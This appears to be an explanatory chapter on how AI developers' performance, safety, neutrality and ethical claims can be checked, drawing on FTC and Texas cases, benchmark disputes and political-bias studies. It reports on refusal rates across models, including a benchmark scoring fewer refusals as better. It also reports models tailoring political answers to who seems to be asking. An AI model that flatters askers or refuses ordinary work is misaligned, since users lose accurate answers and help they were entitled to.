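Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, tested Shumer's Reflection 70B within days of its release. The model performed about as well as the older Llama 3 70B and clearly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but Artificial Analysis couldn't match his scores through his private API either, according to Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false*. Some users noticed that the API's replies mentioned Claude and suspected that it was passing their messages on to Anthropic's model.

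A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem along with weights, data and code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post mortem report* (2024) compares his new scores with the original ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's result in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.9% |
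| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Chaudhary attributed the inflated mathematics scores to a bug in the evaluation code. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, 2024). Both men seem to have suffered only damage to their reputations.

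The suspicion about Claude was harder to settle. Chaudhary denied that the API had ever used Claude and said it ran on Glaive's own computers. But he was not a neutral investigator, since Shumer had a small investment in Glaive. A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat objected that a month was long enough to train a new model that mentions Claude on its own. If Shumer had published a hash of the weights in September, readers could at least have confirmed that the October files existed when the complaints began.

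### HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates on recorded interviews and games. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA had examined one use of the software, hiring people early in their careers, which HireVue called "a representative use case".

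HireVue also released the audit report, so anyone could compare the two. The quoted words appear in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), but ORCAA also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging example because hard cases are more informative. The audit didn't cover the assessments HireVue tailors to individual clients, and ORCAA took HireVue's word on which fixes it had completed.

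Journalists and other auditors accused HireVue of using a narrow audit as publicity, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue replied that it had published the report and named the specific use case in its announcement. Its chief data scientist added that the audited assessment overlapped substantially with those most candidates take, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. Even if both points are true, anyone who read only the announcement would have misunderstood what ORCAA concluded.

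The audit itself was useful. ORCAA described how HireVue checks its scores against the four-fifths rule, a test used in American employment law. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, the ratio is 0.70/0.75 = 0.93. A ratio below 0.8 would suggest discrimination. Analysis prompted by the audit also found that the software set aside recordings from some ethnic groups for human review more often than others, mostly because of very short answers. HireVue then changed how it handled short answers.

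HireVue faced no known penalty over the announcement. An earlier complaint about a different claim also seems to have led to no ruling. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told US regulators that HireVue misleadingly denied using facial recognition while scoring candidates' facial expressions. EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, lists no decision. The dispute probably matters less now because HireVue has stopped building facial analysis into new assessments.

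### Deception, substantiation and sales talk

That complaint went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It has no compute threshold, so it covers many startups that the frontier laws leave out.

A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A company can also deceive by omission, for example by reporting a test result without the conditions that made it look good.

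Substantiation is the duty to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case without showing that the claim is false. How strong the evidence must be depends on the kind of claim, the harm if it is wrong, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, the company must have it. For the counselling company, an error could contribute to a death and a serious test costs about $51,000, so the FTC would probably expect more than a few trial conversations.

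The law leaves room for sales talk, or puffery, which is praise so general that no reasonable customer would treat it as a fact. The same word can fall on either side of the line. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a consultant's commentary, argues that "aligned" and "sandboxed" may be harmless colour in one place and testable product claims in another. The counselling company's website might contain all of these:

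| Statement | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A kinder way to talk" | Sales talk | No test could settle it |
| "The best AI counsellor" | Sales talk, unless a ranking or score appears beside it | A ranking makes the comparison measurable |
| "Never encourages self-harm" | Objective claim | A single transcript could disprove it |
| "Clinically tested" | Objective claim | The company must have the tests it refers to |
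| "Aligned with your wellbeing" | Depends on the context | Next to a list of things the assistant won't do, it sounds like a promise about behaviour |

American states have similar laws, and their attorneys general can enforce them. Three of the next four cases come from the FTC and one from Texas.

### IntelliVision

IntelliVision, a Californian company, makes facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had been trained on millions of faces, worked with "zero gender or racial bias", and couldn't be fooled by a photo or video.

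Outsiders could check the accuracy and bias claims because the US standards agency NIST tests facial recognition algorithms and publishes the results. They couldn't check the size of the training set, because only IntelliVision had the records. According to Commissioner Andrew Ferguson's summary of the complaint in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the software wasn't among the hundred best algorithms NIST had tested, and its error rates differed substantially by sex and race. The complaint also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on 100,000 faces and had too little evidence for its categorical claim about photos and videos.

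IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The FTC's order, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, lasts 20 years and requires no payment. IntelliVision may not make claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing by qualified people. It must also record the dates, methods and results of its tests, along with anything that contradicts them.

Ferguson's statement is especially relevant to vague alignment claims. He did not think equal error rates were necessarily the right definition of an unbiased system, and he noted that people disagree about this on philosophical and political grounds. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he thought the company had to be able to support every interpretation a reasonable customer might give it, including equal error rates.

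This was one commissioner's reasoning, though Ferguson was chairing the agency by the following year. Under that reasoning, leaving "encourages" undefined would not protect the counselling company. If customers could reasonably take the word to cover helping with a farewell note, the company would need evidence about that too.

### Workado

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers and students. From November 2022 it advertised the detector, claiming at various times that it was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and that it had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

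According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company's underlying model was a free one from Hugging Face that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had posted their test results online. Anyone who knew which model Workado was using could have found the results.

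The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written examples. Workado had not itself tested the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

The FTC called this barely better than a coin toss for people who wanted to know whether a detector would flag their AI-written copy. That is fair for AI-written text but too harsh for the tool as a whole. If half of the test examples were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model must have got 95.8% of the human-written ones right:

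(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

This model would mislabel about 4% of human writing as AI-written, while a coin flip would mislabel half. But the model missed nearly half of the AI-written text, and Workado had no basis for advertising 98% accuracy.

The FTC approved the final order in August 2025. In the agency's decision, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company "neither admits nor denies" the allegations. It must email eligible customers about the settlement and keep the evidence behind any future claims. More unusually, it must also post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). If every small developer did this, their claims would be easier to check.

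Makers of derivative models could easily repeat Workado's mistake. The students' 98.3% was a real measurement, honestly reported, but it became misleading when Workado applied it to a different use. The counselling company would be doing much the same if it advertised its assistant with safety scores from the base model's card.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage.

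The public had little chance of checking this claim, because the software ran inside hospitals' record systems and judging a summary means comparing it with a patient's private file. Staff at the four or more large Texas hospitals that used it could have noticed individual errors. But by the rule of three, confirming such a low rate would have taken about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, each checked by a clinician able to recognise one. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a check, more than 5.4 million by 2024. At the advertised limit, those would contain up to 54 severe hallucinations, if the rate was per summary.

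The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and could demand information from the company. The office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they "may have deceived hospitals". Elsewhere it accused Pieces more bluntly of making deceptive claims, but it gave no measured error rate.

Pieces signed an agreement that imposed no financial penalty. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harms. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices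 Healthcare Investigation*, reports that these duties run until 2029 and that the state will monitor Pieces periodically.

The settlement never established the true rate, so hospitals that relied on the number for patient safety still don't know whether it was right. Texas didn't publish its own figure, and neither side published a test that others could use to calculate one. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "severe", since Pieces said that it was still developing a way to classify hallucinations by risk and that the wider industry had none. The rate could be well below or far above 1 in 100,000, depending on how broadly "severe" is defined.

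### Cox Media Group

Cox Media Group, an American media company, and two marketing firms sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They claimed that it used AI to pick up conversations near phones, smart televisions and smart speakers, then showed advertisements to people nearby who seemed ready to buy. They also claimed these people had agreed to it.

A business that bought Cox Media Group's listening service couldn't see how it worked, although it might have noticed advertisements going to the wrong places. The news site 404 Media drew attention to the sales pitch in 2023. The FTC, which can demand internal documents, alleged that the listening technology didn't exist. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the companies behind the service had bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a markup.

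The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC finalised the orders in August 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026). FTC settlements like these are not court findings, and companies usually sign them without admitting the allegations.

Cox had overstated how invasive its product was. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the FTC said the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked. Proving its claims would therefore not have made the product legal. A counselling app could have a similar problem if it truthfully advertised that it had trained on every client's private sessions.

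### What made a claim checkable

These claims were easier to examine when they were specific, when outsiders could test the product, and when examiners could demand documents, but no case fully met all three conditions.

| Case | Specific claim | What outsiders could test or read | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B | Benchmark scores | Weights and an API | Which model the API had served |
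| HireVue | A "representative" audit | The audit report | Whether the assessments outside the audit were fair |
| IntelliVision | Rank, training size and "zero" bias | NIST's results | How well the software resisted photos and videos |
| Workado | 98.3% accuracy | The students' published results | The detector's accuracy on customers' own marketing copy |
| Pieces | Less than 1 severe error in 100,000 | Almost nothing | The true error rate |
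| Cox | A technology that listens to conversations | Only where the advertisements went | Little of importance |

A precise number did not by itself make a claim easy to check. Pieces made the most precise safety claim of the six, and it is the only one nobody resolved, because outsiders had neither the summaries nor a definition of a severe error. Workado's number was easy to check because it came from a public test of a public model.

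Documents mattered most when the claim was about how a company had built its product. Testing IntelliVision's software on more faces would not have shown that the company had used 100,000 faces to build it instead of millions. Testing could not have verified the counselling company's claim about consent for its data either.

Outside testers were also much faster than regulators. Artificial Analysis contradicted Shumer within about four days. The FTC's final order against Workado came 33 months after the company's advertisements started in November 2022, and Workado had already dropped the claim by then. A fine-tuned model might go through a dozen versions in 33 months. Regulators can force a company to change, but users who need to know whether this month's assistant is safe will usually have to rely on tests by others.

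### Free, anonymous and foreign developers

The companies in the FTC and Texas cases were all American businesses that sold products or services. Many developers in this field are outside the US or sell nothing, and it is much less certain that the same laws apply to them.

A company that gives its model away can still fall under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which covers practices "in or affecting commerce". Workado's detector was free for limited use from November 2022 and had a paid subscription only from September 2023, yet the FTC's complaint covered advertisements from the whole period. Section 5 probably also covers a startup that releases free weights to attract customers for its paid services, but not a hobbyist who earns nothing from an uploaded model. The FTC has little authority over genuine nonprofits, which could exclude some university groups and charities, although state officials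 may still have powers over them.

Anonymous developers are mainly a practical problem. The FTC could demand account records from Hugging Face, but these might contain only an email address, which could leave the agency with no one to enforce an order against. Asking the platform to remove the model or correct its card would often be more realistic, though copies and derivatives would remain in circulation, some with the false claim still attached.

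Section 5 can apply to foreign developers, since Congress confirmed in 2006 that it covers foreign conduct likely to cause foreseeable harm in the United States. But collecting evidence or money from a company with no American staff or assets usually requires help from that company's government. European Union law lets authorities require a trader to provide evidence for factual claims in its advertising, but this rule also applies only to businesses.

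Consumer law is therefore strongest against companies like the hypothetical counselling startup, which has a name, an address and paying users. Outsiders' own tests of the weights are a better safeguard against an unknown account that uploads an "uncensored but safe" derivative for free, where the law is weakest.

### Safety statements as product claims

None of these cases settled whether a general statement about AI safety is a claim about a product. An investigation of the largest developers may test that question. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites a report by Axios. The agency asked for marketing materials and for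 internal documents on how the companies describe their products' abilities and risks. The demands don't show that either company broke the law.

The FTC hasn't said whether it is building a deception case. If it is, the companies could argue that research papers and safety policies inform specialists and don't persuade anyone to buy a subscription. The FTC could answer that customers hear about those documents and choose a product partly because of them. The states' suits against OpenAI may test the same point under state law.

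Small developers can make this argument less easily. A startup rarely has a separate research department whose publications its customers never see, and its safety statement is often on the same page as the "subscribe" button. Model cards are a less obvious case, but developers rely on them when choosing a base model, and businesses can be victims of deception too, as Workado's and Cox's customers were.

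The investigation could also discourage testing. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to ask the evaluation nonprofit METR for information, so a regulator may obtain an evaluator's notes. O'Neil told The Markup that lawyers had turned down her audits because a company that learns of a problem it can't fix loses "plausible deniability".

This is poor legal advice for a company that wants to advertise its safety. Without tests, the company has no reasonable basis for an objective claim, and making the claim without that basis is itself the violation. The advice works only for a company that makes no checkable claims. A nervous startup might therefore delete "never encourages self-harm" from its website without changing the assistant, which would make its advertising more honest but wouldn't make its users any safer.

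### When the company fails

A company may not last as long as a 20-year order. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that people use as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had once been valued at more than $1 billion and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of that valuation, subject to court approval.

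In the United States, a bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Regulators can usually continue to enforce consumer protection law, but they have to join the other creditors to collect money. Lenders with collateral are normally paid first, and people with ordinary claims share what is left. Anyone who buys the company's assets often takes them free of its debts. A family could therefore prove that a failed company's safety claim was false and still receive very little, while the same chatbots keep operating under a new owner.

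The FTC's order against IntelliVision binds the company's successors and requires notice within 14 days of any bankruptcy filing. Such terms help only when an order is already in place, and most small developers will never be under one.

Bankruptcy can also scatter the evidence needed to check an old claim, which includes the version of the model that was running at the time, its instructions, the test records and often the conversations themselves. When Character.AI announced the auction result, it promised that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Forty-two attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). They had good reason to protect these private chats, but the chats are also the best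 record of what the chatbots told people.

A ten-person counselling startup could disappear with much less publicity. Its engineers would find other jobs, and its servers would eventually be shut down. An auditor could still find out whether the company's claims had been true if it already held the test records and a copy of the weights under a confidentiality agreement.

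## How can claims of neutrality, faith or ethical purpose be checked?

Most of the disputed claims described above were about measurable performance, but projects with a political, religious or ethical mission also make claims about values. These claims raise the separate questions of whether the values are good and whether the model does what its developer's published values say it should (conformance). Testing can't settle the first question, because people who agree on what a model does can still disagree about whether it should. It can partly settle the second, and the tester doesn't need to share the values. For example, an atheist can check whether a Catholic assistant describes Catholic teaching correctly.

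### A written standard comes first

If a developer hasn't written down its values, whoever grades the answers has to supply their own standard, and standards for "neutral" differ. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used language models to judge encyclopedia articles, lists eight conditions for a neutral article, such as presenting all significant viewpoints proportionally and not exaggerating fringe views. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues instead look for the answer that earns high and roughly equal approval from both sides of a dispute. An article that gives a fringe view little space could meet the first standard but fail the second if the people who hold that view make up one of the sides.

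A useful standard also covers how the assistant treats users who don't share its values. The claim "upholds Christian values" doesn't specify whether an assistant would explain the Quran or help write a speech in favour of legal abortion. Acutis AI, the Catholic project, is easier to test on doctrine because the Catechism of the Catholic Church sets it out in 2,865 numbered paragraphs. A tester could turn a sample of these into questions and ask a theologian to grade the answers, though the Catechism doesn't determine what the assistant should say about tax rates.

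### Measuring political slant

The most common method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and have it pick one of the listed answers. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and places the respondent on economic and social scales, each from −10 to +10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave it to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, varying details such as the wording and the order of the options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all strongly influenced the scores.

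Debevc and colleagues warn against reading the near-centre scores of the smallest models as evidence of moderate politics. They reconstructed the test's scoring formula, and their figures imply that a model answering at random would average zero and land within four points of the centre on the economic scale about 95% of the time.

A model can also look neutral by declining to answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) notes that most assistants say they have no personal opinions when asked directly about abortion. A test that only asks directly will record them as neutral.

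Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt didn't identify the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models mostly took the unidentified asker for a researcher, pollster or academic, so a standard test may partly measure how models tailor their answers to academics.

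Even a stable questionnaire result may not predict how a model handles a real decision. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss voting questionnaire. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked for a yes or no. Of the eight that answered often enough to analyse, five agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. The questionnaire had four possible answers instead of two, which could explain some of the difference in scores, but probably not the shift towards the centre.

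Paired prompts come closer to ordinary use. The tester sends two requests that differ only in political direction, such as essays for and against gun control, and compares how much help the model gives. In Anthropic's version of this test, its own Claude models scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). An AI grader produced these scores, and they depend partly on which grader is used. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5 changed Llama 4's score the most. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one reply hadn't done what the user asked.

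Small developers can easily write pairs for their own claims. Suppose the counselling company says its assistant "respects every client's beliefs". A tester could write 200 pairs in which one client is thinking of joining a church and the other of leaving one. If the assistant treats both clients alike in 170 pairs, is warmer to the one leaving in 22 and is warmer to the one joining in 8, it probably has a slant, because an assistant without one would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 only 1.6% of the time.

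The most expensive method is to ask people on several sides. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans state their own position on some of 20 contested issues and rate AI replies without knowing which model wrote them. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be a reply's average approval from the two sides, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers first discard any reply if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. Of the remaining replies, the one with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂| is the most neutral. Without the first step, a reply that both sides disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral.

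| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a short paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default replies were almost perfectly balanced, but they passed the first step on only 5% of the issues because other replies usually pleased both sides more. The result in the last row is encouraging for startups because it took only an instruction to achieve. However, some people dislike any answer that includes the other side's view. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced reply than for a reply that argued their case.

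### One product line, five results

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures of political bias in chat models: their answers to questionnaires, the slant of their policy recommendations, the tone of their comments about politicians, and their use of phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. All 20 models tested, many of them small, leaned left to some degree. Google's Gemma 1.1, with 2 billion parameters, leaned least.

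Rozado also included two models that he had trained to be slanted, which is a good way to check the methods. LeftwingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT favoured Republican phrases only slightly. He suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, a score of zero on that measure isn't the political middle.

In 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and presented both sides 57%. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said the tests didn't reflect how most people use its products, according to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, a reprint of the Post's article.

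These methods can give very different impressions of the same product. Elon Musk promotes xAI's Grok as "truth-seeking", and researchers have tested it in at least five ways:

| Source | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado | Grok Beta | Leaned left, but less than 18 of the 20 chat models |
| Axios, reporting Anthropic's test | Grok 4 | 96% even-handed |
| Stray and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Almost equal approval from both sides |
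| Barmettler | Grok 4.20 | Voted no in 45 of 48 referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative |
| The Decoder, reporting the Washington Post's test | Grok 4.3 | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning ones |

Some of the differences may be real changes between versions. But a company that wanted to advertise a neutral model could pick whichever method made its model look neutral. Ferguson's argument about IntelliVision's undefined "bias" would also apply to an undefined "neutral".

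None of these results shows whether Grok is truth-seeking, because that is a claim about facts. When the evidence favours one side, an accurate answer may please that side more, so Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values. To test truth-seeking, a checker could ask factual questions with well-established answers, half of them awkward for the left and half for the right, and compare the error rates for the two halves.

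### A Christian model and a Christian benchmark

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built its model Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Gab's AI as one of several alternatives from conservative social media companies. These companies argue that mainstream chatbots already have a worldview, so people who reject it need their own models.

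The Decoder reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one in the Washington Post's test. Gab didn't respond to the newspaper. If "conservative principles" means that Arya should argue for conservative positions, the result is strong evidence that Arya doesn't follow them. It is much weaker evidence about Christian values, because Christians disagree about most of the policies in such tests. The Decoder suggests that Grok may lean left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. The same could be true of Arya.

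In July 2025, Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, published the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which used 1,229 questions to score 28 models on seven aspects of a good life, including relationships, health, and faith and spirituality. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the weakest areas. The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a single low score heavily. A model with 80 on six aspects and 10 on faith would have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of 59.

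Gloo argues that AI should help people flourish as whole persons, not just avoid harming them. A secular critic could accept every score and still object to making faith one of the seven aspects of flourishing, and more testing can't resolve that objection.

### Fewer refusals as an ethical position

Nous Research, a startup that fine-tunes open-weight models, describes its Hermes models as neutrally aligned. It regards frequent refusals as a fault and believes a model should follow the user's instructions without making moral judgements of its own. It thinks any limits should be built into the system around the model.

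This is fairly easy to test. For Hermes 4, released in 2025, Nous wrote 166 requests of kinds that leading models usually refuse. Hermes 4 scored 57% in its reasoning mode, compared with about 17% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, but Nous reversed the scoring for three categories, including suicide and self-harm, so that a refusal counted as the right answer. Nous objects to models making moral judgements, but these exceptions are moral judgements of its own, and users can check whether Hermes keeps to them.

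Fewer refusals don't make a model politically neutral. In Rozado's ranking, an earlier model, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, leaned further left than 17 of the other 19 models. Mistral's own assistant, built on the same base model, leaned further left than only six. Nous had trained Hermes 2 mainly on text written by GPT-4, so the slant may have come from that text.

### Ethical data

Developers who call their training data ethical usually mean that they had permission to use it. In June 2025, the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a collection of eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it and found them comparable to Meta's early Llama models of that size. Since the collection is public, anyone can pick documents at random and look up their licences.

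A licence label can be wrong, because people sometimes post other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant. The Common Pile calls this licence laundering and reports trying to avoid sources where it seemed likely. Even a valid licence is weak evidence of consent to AI training. Someone who put a blog under an open licence in 2008 agreed to reuse but probably wasn't thinking of language models.

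When the data is private, a developer can apply to Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies generative models. All the training data must be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or provided under a contract with the rights holder. Fairly Trained bases its decision on a written submission:

| What Fairly Trained examines | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|
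| The developer's account of its data sources and its right to use each one | That the list is complete |
| Its process for checking that suppliers own the rights they sell | That staff follow the process and suppliers are honest |
| Its process for recording which data it used in each training run | That the records match what actually happened |

The certifier doesn't search the dataset or test the model, though it can withdraw a certificate if a submission turns out to be misleading. Attested training, described earlier, could supply the evidence missing from the last row. Small developers can qualify. In 2024, KL3M, from the legal technology startup 273 Ventures, became the first language model to qualify.

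The counselling company would probably not get the certificate, because its base model's developer trained on scraped web pages. Even if a model trained only on the company's transcripts got the certificate, this wouldn't support the company's claim about consent, because the certificate concerns copyright. A clinic might own the rights to session notes that its clients never agreed to share.

### Mission and control

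For claims about a company's structure, the evidence is in legal documents, only some of which are public.

| Claim | Documents that could confirm it | Can outsiders read them? |
|---|---|---|
| "We are a nonprofit" | US tax authority's list of exempt organisations; annual Form 990 | Yes, but churches don't have to file the form |
| "A nonprofit controls us" | Charter, list of shareholders, agreements on who appoints directors | Usually only the charter |
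| "We are a public benefit corporation" | Charter filed with the state | Yes, sometimes for a fee |
| "Safety comes before profit" | Charter or board rules on who can stop a release; investor agreements; minutes | Usually only the charter |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. In Delaware, where many startups register, its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. This is a weaker duty than putting safety first. The company has to report on its progress to shareholders every two years but doesn't have to publish the report. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2%, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a user harmed by the company can't.

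A charter can go further by binding directors to the company's mission. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters. A ten-person startup could adopt a similar clause for the price of a few hours of a lawyer's time.

Governance documents show who has power but not how they use it. The counselling company's head of safety may be able to stop a release, but her veto means little if investors control the board and can dismiss her the next day. An auditor should read the investor agreements and ask for the minutes of a meeting where safety concerns delayed a release.

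### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In the United States, a developer may also have to meet the government's definition of neutrality. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), defines the first, "truth-seeking", as answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, developers may not intentionally build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

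These rules have no compute threshold, so they cover a startup that sells an adapted model to an agency. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, as Government Executive (2025) reported. Suppliers that don't comply risk losing their contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

Agencies rely heavily on suppliers' documents, such as model cards and usage policies. Briefly's *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* quotes the memo as telling agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, and to expect more information from companies closer to the model's developer. Asking less of a company that only resells the model is reasonable, but a reseller that adds its own instructions may change the model's slant more than anyone else in the supply chain.

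Supporters can argue that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that officials shouldn't rely on answers shaped by someone's hidden agenda. Rozado recommended procurement standards on bias before the order was issued. The main objection is that the government also decides what counts as ideology. Brookings points out that the order's list of ideological biases includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are also subjects of academic research. A supplier whose model scores well on all three measures of slant could still not know whether the model complies.

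### The FTC's proposal on steered answers

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply similar ideas to AI products sold to the public. The agency reads AI companies' marketing as a promise of the most accurate answer possible. According to the proposal, as summarised in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), consumers believe this promise and accept more than 90% of outputs without checking them. The agency therefore reasons that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers its model towards another goal.

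This could apply even if the goal is to avoid discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that complying with a Colorado law against AI discrimination could put a company at risk. The FTC argues that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict.

Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), companies could avoid the problem by clearly disclosing that their model puts other objectives ahead of those users asked for or would expect. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* adds that the disclosure would have to be repeated and conspicuous. An openly Catholic assistant could therefore carry less legal risk than one that claims to be neutral but has an undisclosed slant.

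The best argument for the proposal is that users can't tell when an answer has been steered towards a hidden goal. Someone who pays for an accurate answer and gets a steered one has a fair complaint, whatever the goal. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. The libertarian Cato Institute agreed that the state laws raise free speech problems but urged the FTC to use its own powers with restraint.

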